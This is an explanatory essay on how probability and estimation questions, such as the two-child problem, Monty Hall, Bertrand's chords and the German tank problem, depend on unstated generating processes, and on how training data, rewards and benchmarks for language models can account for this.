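# Training Models to Surface Hidden Assumptions in Questions That Seem to Have One Answer

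## What it means for an answer to depend on an unstated process

Some questions in probability and estimation look complete but have more than one correct answer, because the answer depends on how the stated facts were selected, observed or reported. That procedure is the generating process of the facts. People who leave it out of a question often haven't noticed that it matters. When a language model answers such a question with a single number, that number depends on some generating process, whether or not the reply mentions one. A hidden assumption is an unstated condition that an answer relies on and that could reasonably be otherwise.

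The standard example is the two-child problem. Mr. Smith has two children, and at least one is a boy. How likely is he to have two sons? If each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, regardless of the other's sex, then two-child families are equally likely to be boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy or girl-girl, in order of birth.

Suppose someone asked Mr. Smith, who has two children, whether he has at least one boy, and he truthfully answered yes. Three of the four equally likely birth orders (boy-boy, boy-girl and girl-boy) fit that answer, and only one has two boys, so the probability that both children are boys is 1/3. Now suppose instead that someone picked one of his children at random and reported that child's sex, which was male. A family with two boys always produces this report, while a mixed family produces it only half the time, so the probability is 1/2.

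| Family | Share of families | Chance of "yes" to "at least one boy?" | Chance of "boy" when a random child is reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy-boy | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Boy-girl | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Girl-boy | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Girl-girl | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, the boy-boy families make up 1/4 out of a total of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, so the probability of two boys is 1/2.

*Variations on the two-child problem* (Börgers and Nour Eddine, 2023) gives an everyday example of each process. In the first, the principal at a school meeting asks families with boys to go to another room, and Mr. Smith, who has two children, gets up. The probability that both are boys is 1/3. In the second, you run into Mr. Smith on the street with a boy he introduces as his son. The probability is now 1/2, provided he chose at random which child to take along. If he would never take a girl for a walk, you learn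 only that he has at least one boy, and the probability is again 1/3.

A single formula covers these cases. Lynch (2011), in *The Two-Child Paradox*, works through both with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The theorem multiplies the prior probability of two boys (1/4) by the chance of the evidence if there are two boys (1), then divides by the overall chance of the evidence. Only the divisor differs between the two cases: it is 3/4 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Let r be the chance that a parent of one boy and one girl reports the boy. Mixed families make up half of all two-child families, so the divisor is 1/4 + r/2, and

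P(two boys, given the report) = (1/4) / (1/4 + r/2) = 1 / (1 + 2r).

The answer is 1/3 if r = 1 and 1/2 if r = 1/2. If r = 0, the answer is 1, which fits a father who mentions a daughter whenever he has one, and so mentions a boy only when he has two. *Martin Gardner's Mistake* (Khovanova, 2011) describes such a father and his opposite, who boasts of as many sons as he can. The boaster would say "I have two boys" if he had them, so when he says "at least one is a boy" he has exactly one, and the answer is 0. The formula above cannot give 0 because it assumes that parents of two boys always make the report. If they make it with probability s, the answer becomes s / (s + 2r), which can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on r and s, and the puzzle doesn't specify either.

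### Gardner's revision and the analyses that followed

Martin Gardner, who wrote the recreational mathematics column in Scientific American, published the two-child problem in May 1959. He gave the answer as 1/3 because three equally probable cases remain once girl-girl is ruled out. Many readers objected. That October, Gardner (1959) conceded in *Mathematical Games* that "the answer depends on the procedure" behind the information, and he described two procedures. If someone chooses a family at random from those with at least one boy, the answer is 1/3. If someone chooses from all two-child families and an informant then names the sex of one child, picking the child at random if the family has one of each, the answer is 1/2. Gardner added that one of the best recent college textbooks had printed the problem "in unanswerable form".

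Scientific American's *Math Puzzle*, a later version of the May column, still gives the first answer, 1/3, despite the correction, and supports it with a bet. Someone flips two coins and tells you that at least one came up heads, "picking this coin at random". If you bet that the other is tails, you should win two times out of three. But the explanation, like the puzzle, leaves open how the person decides what to tell you. You will win two times out of three if the person announces heads whenever either coin shows it, but only half the time if the person picks one of the two coins at random and names whichever face it shows.

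Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982), in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, examined the family of puzzles in which at least one of a pair has some property and the question is whether both do. They recommended modeling both the outcome and the statistical experiment that produced it. Falk, in *Conditional Probabilities* (1986), turned this into a working rule that one should condition on the datum as it was obtained, not on something inferred from it. Her example is a woman expecting twins, where two boys, two girls and one of each are equally likely beforehand. A test on cells from one fetus, chosen at random, shows a boy. Two boys are twice as likely as a mixed pair to give that result, so the probability of two boys is 2/3. Conditioning only on the inference that the twins are not both girls would wrongly give 1/2.

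Computer scientists have built the same distinction into their notation. Neufeld and Finnestad (2021), in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, ask how an AI should handle such puzzles and draw on two earlier proposals. Judea Pearl uses one variable for an event and another for the report of it, so that "there is a boy" and "someone told me there is a boy" can have different probabilities. Glenn Shafer asks for a protocol that specifies how the information could have arrived, including answers to questions that nobody asked. Under either proposal, anyone who writes the problem out in full must give a value for r.

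Nickerson (1996), in *Ambiguities and Unstated Assumptions in Probabilistic Reasoning*, reviewed several such problems and explained why arguments over them last so long. When a problem omits essential information, the solver has to assume something first. Different assumptions lead to different conclusions, and if nobody states them, disagreement follows "even among experts". Nickerson also discussed why some problems are hard even when nothing is missing. The two difficulties need separate tests, since a model that answers the two-child problem badly may have overlooked the unstated process, or may get the arithmetic wrong even when the process is stated.

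Experts did the same with a later variant. In 2010 the puzzle designer Gary Foshee told an audience that he had two children, added "One is a boy born on a Tuesday", and asked how likely he was to have two sons. Many mathematicians answered 13/27. Sex and weekday give 14 equally likely types of child and 196 types of two-child family; 27 of these include a boy born on a Tuesday, and 13 of the 27 have two boys. Khovanova shows that 13/27 is correct if you stop a random father of two, ask "Yes or no, do you have a son born on a Tuesday?", and he says yes. If the father instead picks one of his children by a coin toss and describes that child's sex and day of birth, the answer is 1/2. If you send away fathers without sons and ask the rest which day a son was born, it is 1/3.

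Khovanova and Lynch agree on the arithmetic but not on what to answer. Lynch holds that 1/2 is correct for the question as Foshee put it, because without other information one must assume that a parent met by chance has chosen a child at random. Khovanova calls the question under-defined because the answer depends on why the father mentioned only the son and only the Tuesday. Gelman (2010), in *Hype about conditional probability puzzles*, is closer to Khovanova's view. He argues that the listener's evidence is Foshee's statement, so "you need a model for what Foshee might be saying".

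Random choice is a sensible default for a chance meeting on a pier, but it is harder to defend for a bare sentence in a puzzle, where Gardner himself first assumed a filtered list of families. Skeptic's *Dice, Mr. Smith, and Monty* answers the claim that one reading is obviously the natural one with the question "Natural to whom?" Some competent people have found 1/3 obvious and others 1/2, but the two groups were solving different problems. Readers can correct a default assumption only if they can see it.

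### Four defects, and uncertainty that is no defect

An unstated generating process is one of four defects that are easy to run together.

Ambiguous wording gives a sentence two meanings. In *Formulation of probability theory problem with subtle condition*, Petrosyan (2024) asked students for the probability "that two randomly chosen people were not born in May". Some took this to mean that the two were not both born in May, which gives 143/144, while others took it to mean that neither was, which gives 121/144. Rewording the sentence removes the ambiguity without any new information about the two people.

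A question is underspecified when its stated facts do not fix one answer, and a missing premise is a particular fact whose absence causes this. For example, "A shop takes 20% off a jacket. What does the jacket cost now?" is clearly worded but omits the original price. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines underspecification formally by considering every state of affairs consistent with the supplied facts and rules. If the quantity in question has the same value in all of them, the answer is known; if several values remain, the question is underspecified. In a guessing game, for instance, the clue "it can swim" leaves both penguin and dolphin as possible answers. The paper distinguishes this from ambiguity, since the clue has only one meaning.

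A presupposition is a claim that anyone who answers a question on its own terms has to accept. It may be true, false or unknown. The question "Why did Gardner never revise his answer of 1/3?" has a false presupposition, because he revised it within five months. Supplying more detail does not help here, and any direct answer repeats the error.

The fourth defect is an unstated generating process, as in this dice problem. You roll two dice, at least one shows a six, and you want the chance that both do. Skeptic describes two ways this could have happened. In the first, one die rolls under the table and the die you can see shows a six, so the chance is 1/6. In the second, you roll blindfolded until a machine dings, which it does exactly when at least one die shows a six. Of the 36 possible rolls, 11 set off the machine, and one of those is the double six, so the chance is 1/11.

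The dice question is also underspecified under the formal definition, and its missing premise is a fact about the process. This kind of underspecification deserves its own name because nothing seems to be missing. Anyone who tries to price the jacket immediately finds that they can't, whereas someone solving the dice question can calculate a number with no sign that a different calculation would have produced an answer just as easily. The Monty Hall game-show puzzle and Bertrand's question about random chords of a circle have the same problem.

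A question can involve uncertainty without depending on an unstated process. Consider "Someone picks a two-child family at random. What is the probability that both children are boys?" The question gives enough information to answer 1/4, even though nobody knows what the family looks like. Similarly, a complete answer to "How many heads will come up in 100 tosses of a fair coin?" includes a range, as in "about 50, and usually between 40 and 60".

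A Bayesian can legitimately get a single answer to the two-child problem by assigning probabilities to the possible processes and averaging over them, and might therefore object that the difference is only one of degree. With even odds between the yes-or-no question and the randomly chosen child, r averages 3/4 and the formula gives 2/5. That answer isn't right under either process, and it depends on the even odds, which are a new hidden assumption. Averaging can help someone who has to bet at once, but someone who could find out how the information arrived would do better to be told that the answer depends on it.

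Not every unstated condition deserves a mention. Börgers and Nour Eddine acknowledge that their assumption of equal numbers of boys and girls is false. If 51% of children were boys, the answer to the yes-or-no version would rise from 0.333 to about 0.342, whereas a change of process can raise it to 0.5. In his May column, Gardner also asked for the probability that Mr. Jones's two children are both girls if the older one is a girl. The answer, 1/2, never caused a dispute. A strange reporting habit could change it, but the ordinary ways of learning an older child's sex all give 1/2.

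### Terms from training and evaluation

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. They can then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts its internal numerical settings so that its replies resemble the examples. One example might pair the two-child problem with a reply that gives 1/3 for the yes-or-no question and 1/2 for the randomly chosen child.

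In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies rather than copying given ones. A scoring procedure assigns each reply a score, called the reward, and training makes the kinds of replies that score highly more likely. If the bare answer "1/3" is rewarded, the model learns to leave out the assumption behind it. But rewarding any caveat teaches the model to add caveats even to the question about Mr. Jones, which doesn't need one.

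A preference pair consists of two replies to the same question and a label for the better one. Developers can train a second model on many such pairs to predict which replies people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. They can also train the original model directly on the pairs. Pairs are useful when a good reply is easier to recognise than to write.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models or track one model over time. Rutherford (2010), in *On the use and misuse of the "Two Children" brainteaser*, found that cognitive scientists had given participants an ambiguous version of the two-child problem, treated one answer as correct and counted the others as errors of intuition. A benchmark that accepted only "1/3" would repeat the mistake. A benchmark also needs control questions, which are complete but otherwise similar to the underspecified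 ones, to show whether a model finds gaps where there are none. For example, the Mr. Jones question could serve as a control for the Mr. Smith question.

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's replies against a rubric, a written list of what a good reply must contain. Developers use one when a correct reply can take many forms, as it can here. A program that searches for the string "1/2" cannot check whether the reply also named the assumption behind that answer. If the rubric's writer overlooked the second process, the judge is likely to mark down a reply that identifies it.

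## Working out which unstated process changes a probability

The method that solved the two-child problem works for any question in which someone learns a fact and has to revise a probability:

1. List the possible states of the world, with the probability of each before anyone reported anything.
2. List the plausible processes behind the report. For each process, write down the chance that this exact report would have appeared in each state.
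3. For each process, apply Bayes' rule: multiply each state's probability by the chance of the report in that state, then divide by the sum of these products.
4. Compare the answers. If they differ, any single number relies on a hidden assumption about the process.

The second step takes the most care, because the report includes everything the listener observed. When a game-show host opens a door, the contestant observes which door he opened, what was behind it, and that he opened one at all. *Likelihood-based solution to the Monty Hall puzzle and a related 3-prisoner paradox* (2020) points out that the same open door can mean different things under different set-ups. Writing out the chances helps because it requires stating the assumptions.

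### Monty Hall

In 1990 Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for Parade magazine, published a reader's question about a game show. One of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers you door 2 instead. Vos Savant said you should switch, because switching wins two times out of three. Thousands of readers wrote to disagree, most of them convinced that the two closed doors were equally likely to hide the car.

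Assume that the car is equally likely to be behind each door. Let a be the chance of everything you saw if the car is behind door 1, and b the chance if it is behind door 2. The car can't be behind door 3, where you saw a goat. The equal starting probabilities cancel, and Bayes' rule gives

P(switching wins) = b / (a + b).

The host's habits determine a and b.

| What the host does | a (car behind door 1) | b (car behind door 2) | Switching wins |
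|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows a goat behind another door and offers the switch; opens door 3 with probability q when the car is behind door 1 | q | 1 | 1/(1 + q) |
| Opens door 2 or door 3 at random, and offers the switch if a goat appears | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shows a goat and offers the switch only to contestants who picked the car | q | 0 | 0 |
| Shows a goat and offers the switch only to contestants who picked a goat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
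| Shows a goat and offers the switch to everyone who picked the car and half of those who didn't, with no preference between doors | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The host in the top row must open door 3 if the car is behind door 2. He has a choice only if you picked the car. Coutinho, Massad and Oliveira (2018), in *Monty Hall problem revisited once more*, explain how his preference changes your odds. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 when he has a choice. If q = 0, he opens it only when he has to, so you are certain to win by switching. If q = 1, he opens it whenever he can, so you learn only that it hides a goat, and the odds are even. Vos Savant's 2/3 is the probability of winning by switching when q = 1/2, which means he has no preference.

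The host who opens a door at random shows you the same goat but leaves you with even odds. If the car were behind door 2, he would have exposed it half the time, so seeing a goat removes the advantage door 2 has when the host deliberately avoids the car. The selective host in the bottom row behaves differently but also leaves you with even odds, because the odds depend only on the ratio of a to b. A list of processes therefore needs only one entry for each ratio, even if several kinds of host produce it.

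Much of the published argument about Monty Hall is about q, but the answer depends far more on whether the host always offers the switch. As q varies, the chance of winning by switching stays between 1/2 and 1, but a host who chooses when to make the offer can reduce it to 0. Alvarado (2024), in *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?*, assumes that the offer doesn't depend on the contestant's pick, and admits that "this is a big assumption". Without it, Alvarado says, the puzzle becomes a trick question, although one could model the host's policy as a further unknown.

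*The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (Gill, 2010) sorts the solutions by how much they assume. All of them assume that the host always opens another door and shows a goat.

- If your first pick has a 1/3 chance of being right, a policy of always switching wins 2/3 of the time, because it wins exactly when the first pick was wrong.
- If the car is equally likely to be behind each door, switching wins with probability at least 1/2 whichever door the host opens, so it never hurts.
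- If the host also has no preference between doors, the probability is 2/3 whichever door he opens.

Gill thinks most of the literature answers the wrong question, because the reader had asked what to do rather than for a probability. "Switch" is good advice for every value of q, while "2/3" is the probability after door 3 opens only if q = 1/2. Gill recommends choosing the first door uniformly at random and then switching, which wins with probability 2/3 wherever the car is. No strategy can guarantee more, because you can't do better than 2/3 against a host who hides the car at random and chooses at random when there are two losing doors to open. A model that replies "switch" therefore relies on fewer assumptions than one that replies "2/3", though it still relies on the host making the offer to everyone.

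### When the report can be taken at face value

Most people use a quicker method than the four steps. They cross out the states that the new fact rules out and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add to 1. The readers who told vos Savant that the two closed doors were equally likely had crossed out door 3 and scaled up the probabilities of the other two.

Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* shows exactly when this shortcut works. The report must be equally likely in every state it leaves open, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. In the two-child problem, a father's yes when asked whether he has at least one boy meets this condition, but a report that a randomly chosen child is a boy doesn't. Crossing out girl-girl therefore gives the right answer only in the first case.

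The condition always holds when the report answers a question whose possible answers can't overlap, such as a yes-or-no question. It also holds when something unrelated to the facts decides which of several such questions gets answered. Suppose a friend draws a card from a shuffled deck and says it is red. The chance that it is a heart is 1/2 if you asked about the color, and also if the friend tossed a coin to choose between naming the color and naming the suit. In both cases, the friend is as likely to say "red" for a heart as for a diamond. Questions like this make good controls because the speaker's habits are unstated, but the ordinary habits all give the same answer.

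The condition also explains why nobody disputed the answer to Gardner's question about Mr. Jones, whose older child is a girl. Suppose Mr. Jones tosses a coin to decide which child to describe, then says "the older one is a girl". He is equally likely to say this whether the younger child is a boy or a girl, so the shortcut gives the right answer, 1/2. If he instead says only "at least one is a girl" after the toss, the listener doesn't know which child the coin picked, and the shortcut fails as it does for Mr. Smith's randomly chosen child.

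In Monty Hall, if the host must show a goat, the shortcut can't be right for both doors he might open, however he chooses between them. If q = 1, it correctly gives 1/2 when he opens door 3. But he then opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so switching is certain to win in that case, while the shortcut still gives 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern prove that whenever there are two possible reports that can both be true but need not be, no way of choosing between them makes the shortcut right for both.

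*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) illustrates this with a fair die. You are told either that the result is in the set 1, 2, 3, 4 or that it is in the set 3, 4, 5, 6. If the result is 3 or 4, which are in both sets, the speaker picks one of the sets at random. When you hear "1, 2, 3, 4", the shortcut gives each of those numbers a probability of 1/4. The correct probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because a 3 or a 4 would have produced the other report half the time. The paper also proposes rules for revising probabilities when nobody knows how the speaker chooses.

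The full procedure also has a weakness, because it relies on someone to think of the processes. Grünwald and Halpern warn that a listener may not know what else the speaker could have said, and may not see the need to ask until after the report arrives. Two listed processes that give different answers prove that the question depends on the process. Agreement among all the listed processes doesn't rule this out, since someone may have left out a process that would change the answer.

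### Bertrand's random chords

The unstated process can also be a method of choosing at random, rather than a report. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked about a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. If someone draws a chord at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? The solver gets no report about this particular chord. The missing information is how the person drew it, which affects the starting probabilities in step 1.

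Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the center of the circle, and chords get longer as they get closer to the center. A chord is therefore longer than the side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the center. How often that happens depends on the method of drawing:

- **Random distance.** Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Half of the points are close enough to the center, so the probability is 1/2.
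- **Random endpoints.** Pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. Its corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if the second point falls on the arc opposite that corner. The probability is 1/3.
- **Random midpoint.** Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The points that are close enough fill a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

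Each method spreads something different evenly (distances, points on the circle or points inside it), and none spreads all three evenly. "At random" doesn't specify which to spread, though it sounds like a description of a process. In *Probability and Ambiguity*, Hayrapetyan (2024) argues that 1/3 is nevertheless the only answer, because the other two methods fix the chord's direction once they have picked a point. The same paper cites a 1962 experiment in which 98 people drew chords "at random" by hand across a circle with the triangle already inside it. Of their chords, 62.8% were longer than the triangle's side, a higher share than any of Bertrand's methods would produce.

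### Whether every probability question has a best answer

*What makes a probability question "well-defined"? (Part II)*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, defends a serious objection to calling any of these questions underspecified. Following the physicist Edwin Jaynes, it argues that a probability describes what someone knows, and people always know something, so there should always be a best estimate.

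The author's main example is a die. Most people who know only that it has six faces will say that the chance of rolling a 2 is 1/6. If they also learn that its average roll is 4.5, not the usual 3.5, many would say that the question no longer has an answer, because countless sets of probabilities have that average. But extra knowledge can't turn a question that has an answer into one that doesn't. The author concludes that people say "undefined" when they mean that the answer is hard to calculate.

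Maximum entropy is a way to calculate it. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁ to p₆ is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is largest when they are all equal and falls as they become more concentrated. The method selects the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts, so that the answer doesn't claim more than the facts support. For a die about which nothing is known, the result is 1/6 for each face. For an average of 4.5, each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the one below it:

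| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The best estimate for the probability of a 2 is therefore about 0.079, but any value from 0 to 0.375 is consistent with the facts. The probability is 0 if, for instance, the die lands on 1 with probability 0.3 and on 6 otherwise, and it is 0.375 if the die lands only on 2 or 6.

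The probability also depends on how someone came to know the 4.5, even when the question uses the same words, "average" and "4.5". If a person rolled a fair die 1,000 times, found that the rolls averaged 4.5, and now picks one of those rolls, the chance that it was a 2 is very close to 0.079. Grünwald and Halpern cite observed averages over many outcomes as a case where entropy methods agree with a full analysis of the process. But the chance that the next roll of the same die will be a 2 is 1/6, because the die is fair and the high average was a fluke. If the 4.5 instead comes from a factory that makes only dice that land on 1 or 6, the chance is 0.

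Outside such special cases, Grünwald and Halpern find that entropy methods usually disagree with the full analysis. They examine minimum relative entropy, which extends the method to people who already hold probabilities and changes those probabilities as little as the new fact allows. In their example, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a lost soldier named Judy Benjamin thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the first of its two areas rather than the second. Minimum relative entropy raises her probability of being in Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.53.

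The probability of Blue would also have gone up if headquarters had given any other odds except even ones. That can't be a correct response to evidence, because if Judy knows that almost any message about Red territory will make Blue likelier, she should raise her probability of Blue before she turns on the radio. In a proper Bayesian analysis, the possible revised probabilities average out to the starting probability.

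Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, applied a different principle to Bertrand's chords. He pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle. The problem doesn't specify which way the observer is facing, how large the circle is, or where it lies. Jaynes argued that if the problem has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on any of these.

Jaynes eliminates Bertrand's methods one at a time. If direction doesn't matter, the probability that a midpoint falls in a given spot depends only on its distance from the center. If size doesn't matter either, the chance that the midpoint lies within a fraction x of the radius must equal x raised to some fixed power k. This rules out random endpoints and leaves random distance (k = 1) and random midpoint (k = 2). Jaynes then imagined a straw that crosses two circles of the same size, one slightly to the side of the other. The two circles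 can have the same pattern of chords only if k = 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the 128 straws that crossed it closely fitted the predicted pattern.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, accepts Jaynes' mathematics but argues that the choice to throw straws had already determined the answer. A straw that lands across two overlapping circles lies along the same line in both, but the two chords have different midpoints. Drory imagines throwing a dart instead, then turning a straw around it until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. A dart that lands inside both circles gives the same midpoint in each but a different chord. If the circle's position must not matter, the dart must now be equally likely to land in equal areas,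 which gives 1/4. Drory also describes an experimenter who spins a needle once to choose a point on the circle and again to choose the chord's direction, in which case the same principles give 1/3.

Drory concedes that the dart method may not be the most natural, but what counts as natural is a further assumption that doesn't follow from symmetry. Jaynes had also conceded that the usual view, that the problem has no definite solution, is a valid interpretation, and that a precise enough machine could toss straws to produce any pattern. His prediction of 1/2 is an excellent answer for someone tossing straws with aim too poor to favor one part of the floor over another, but it doesn't establish what "random" means to a user who hasn't mentioned straws.

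In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel says there are only two ways to resolve the paradox, either by separating it into several distinct problems or by showing that it is a single well-posed one. Shackel argues that the leading attempt to separate it, by the philosopher Louis Marinoff, also fails.

Symmetry supports the objection most strongly for the preference q in Monty Hall. Vos Savant wrote "say, No. 3", and nothing suggests that the host favors one door over the other. Gill explains that a Bayesian who knows nothing about the host will treat the doors alike and answer 2/3. Someone who treats probabilities as long-run frequencies will say that the probability is unknown, for the same reason. The Bayesian's 2/3 is a reasonable bet, though Gill stresses that it doesn't predict what would happen if the show repeated this situation many times. Swapping the doors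 changes nothing you know, but no such swap connects a host who always offers the switch with one who offers it only to winners, so symmetry can't be used to judge how likely each host is.

The LessWrong author accepts a similar limit. If someone draws a die from a bucket of dice of unknown shapes and sizes and rolls it, you know that 4 is a better guess for the average result than a trillion. But the author admits that you may have no workable way to turn what you know into a number. Making one up can do more harm than good. A commenter on the essay proposes reserving the term "well-defined" for questions whose premises determine one correct answer. People can still estimate answers to other questions, and sometimes have to, but they shouldn't claim that those estimates are correct.

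That seems the better use of the term for anyone writing or grading questions, because two sensible people can read the same question, assign different probabilities to the possible processes, and get different answers without either making a mistake. A grader who marks one of them wrong is penalizing their assumptions. The objection does show that someone who must bet can always find a number to bet on, but that number depends on those assumptions.

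### Averaging over the processes in the two-child problem

If a model has to give one number for the two-child problem, it can average over the processes. If the yes-or-no question and the randomly chosen child are equally likely beforehand, the result is 2/5, or 0.4. The report is evidence about which process produced it, so it is wrong to give the two answers, 1/3 and 1/2, equal weight, which would yield 5/12, or about 0.417.

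The question produces a report of a boy more often than the random choice does, so hearing about a boy makes it more likely that someone asked the question.

| Process | Weight before the report | Chance of the report | Product | Weight after the report | Chance of two boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| Random child | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/2 |

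Dividing each product by their sum, 5/8, gives weights of 3/5 and 2/5 after the report. The combined probability of two boys is then 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.4. More generally, if the yes-or-no question has prior weight w, the answer is 1 / (2 + w), which falls from 1/2 to 1/3 as w rises from 0 to 1.

The same mistake is possible in the Monty Hall problem, where q is the chance that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. If every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, averaging the answers 1/(1 + q) gives about 0.69. The correct method averages q first, which gives 1/2, and then uses that average in the formula to get 2/3. Gill reports that a well-known 1991 paper by four academics made an error about this kind of symmetric uncertainty, and that nobody noticed for 20 years.

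The 0.4 depends on the equal weights and also on the assumption that anyone who asks a question will ask about boys, which nothing in the puzzle confirms or rules out. If the questioner is equally likely to ask about girls, the chance that the question leads to a report of a boy falls from 3/4 to 3/8. The random-child process is then the more likely explanation, and the combined answer rises to 3/7, or about 0.43.

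A probability of 0.4 correctly summarizes one person's uncertainty, and it is a fair price for a bet between people who share the same assumptions. But if a user pays 40 cents on a model's advice for a ticket that pays $1 if Mr. Smith has two boys, the ticket's value depends on how the user's information was obtained. It is worth about 33 cents if someone asked Mr. Smith the yes-or-no question, so the user overpaid by nearly 7 cents, but 50 cents if someone picked a child at random, so the user gained 10 cents.

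The user may well know which of these happened. Perhaps they were in the room when someone asked the question, and left that out because it didn't seem to matter. From "0.4" alone they can't tell that this detail would change the answer, or work back to the 1/3 that applies to them. The number also looks the same as a 0.4 that depends on no unstated process, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn with two red balls and three blue ones. Gill's conclusion about Monty Hall applies here too: "The honest answer is not one mathematical solution but a range of solutions." If a reply about Mr. Smith gives 1/3 for the yes-or-no question and 1/2 for the random child, a user who knows what happened can pick the right one, and a user who doesn't can apply their own weights.

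## Working out how data were collected before giving an estimate

Averages, totals and rates can depend on an unstated process, just as the answer to the two-child problem does. Even when the figures in a question are accurate and the arithmetic is correct, the estimate can be wrong because of how the figures were collected. The Bayes procedure works here too, but it is often quicker to ask which cases could have got into the data, how often each kind would, and whether anyone acted on them before the outcome was recorded.

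### Counting families or asking children

Suppose a town has equal numbers of families with one, two and three children, so the mean is 2 children per family. A researcher who asks every child at the school "How many children are there in your family?" gets a higher average, even though every child answers correctly, because larger families have more children there to answer. With one family of each size, the six children answer 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, which averages 14/6, or about 2.33.

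This is size-biased sampling, in which a group's chance of getting into the data is proportional to its size. Arratia and Goldstein (2010), in *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility*, give the general rule. Let X be the size of a group picked at random, and X* the size of the group that a randomly picked person belongs to. Then

P(X* = k) = k × P(X = k) / E[X],

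where E[X] is the mean size of a group. In their example, students report how many people sat at their cafeteria table. Twenty percent ate alone, 30% in pairs, 30% in threes and 20% in fours, so the average answer is 2.5. But 40% of the tables had one person, 30% had two, 20% had three and only 10% had four, an average of 2 people per table.

The gap depends on how much the groups vary in size. Preston's *Family Size Distribution* gives the mean family size that children report as C = W + V/W, where W is the mean number of children per woman and V is the variance of that number. In the town, W is 2 and V is 2/3, so C is 2 + 1/3. If every family had three children, V would be 0 and both methods would give 3. A question about such a town makes a good control because the answer doesn't depend on whom the researcher asked.

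In real populations, averaging family size over children instead of mothers can reverse a trend. American women who had most of their children in the 1930s had about 2.3 each on average, and those at their peak childbearing age in the 1950s had about 2.7. But Preston reports that children of the Depression came from families averaging 4.9 children, and baby boomers from families averaging 4.5. Family sizes varied much less during the baby boom, which lowered the children's average even as the mothers' average rose.

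A researcher who kept the individual answers can undo the bias by weighting each answer by one over the number of children in the family. The six children then count as three families, and the mean is 2 again. The average answer alone isn't enough to correct the bias, because a town with three two-child families for every three-child family would also produce an average answer of 2.33, but its true mean is 2.25. A survey of children also can't show how many couples have no children.

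The children's figure is the right answer for someone who wants to know how large a family the average child grows up in. Preston notes that 38% of US households in 1980 contained a child under 17, while 59% of the population lived in such a household. A user who asks "How common is it to live with children?" could reasonably mean either percentage.

The same weighting gives the answer of 1/2 in the two-child problem, where a family with two boys counts twice as much as a family with one boy and one girl. It also applies outside surveys. If the gaps between buses alternate between 5 and 15 minutes, three-quarters of passengers who arrive at random times arrive during a long gap. The average wait is therefore 6.25 minutes, rather than 5 minutes, which is half the average gap.

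### Estimating a total from serial numbers

During the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German tank production from the serial numbers of captured and destroyed tanks. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the formula. Suppose that the tanks carry the numbers 1 to N, that the analysts see k different tanks, and that every set of k tanks is equally likely. The k numbers leave k + 1 gaps, which are equal on average, so the highest number is on average k(N + 1)/(k + 1). Setting this equal to the highest number actually seen, m, and solving for N gives the estimate

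N ≈ m(1 + 1/k) − 1.

For four tanks with a highest number of 60, the estimate is 60 × 1.25 − 1 = 74.

Even when the sampling is uniform, "estimate" can mean more than one thing. The formula is unbiased, so its errors average to zero over many samples. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023) notes that the maximum likelihood estimate, the total that makes the observed numbers most probable, is the highest number, 60. A Bayesian who starts with all totals equally likely gets a mean of 88.5. These answers summarize the uncertainty differently, but all assume the same method of collection.

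The estimate of 74 can be meaningless if the numbers were collected differently. Suppose the four numbers are 51, 54, 57 and 60. The formula uses only the highest number and the count, so it still gives 74. But if all four tanks came from one batch, we can at best estimate the size of that batch, not how many other batches there were. For a run of consecutive numbers with an unknown starting point, Clark and colleagues derive the estimate s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1, where s is the difference between the highest and lowest numbers seen. Here s is 9, so the batch has an estimated 14 tanks.

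The numbers are some evidence of this. In a uniform sample of four from 74 tanks, they would fall this close together only about once in 200 samples. If they had been 19, 40, 42 and 60, there would be no such evidence, and the formula for an unknown starting point would give 67, not far from 74. A model that has the full list of numbers can therefore check whether they look like a uniform sample, as well as mention the assumption.

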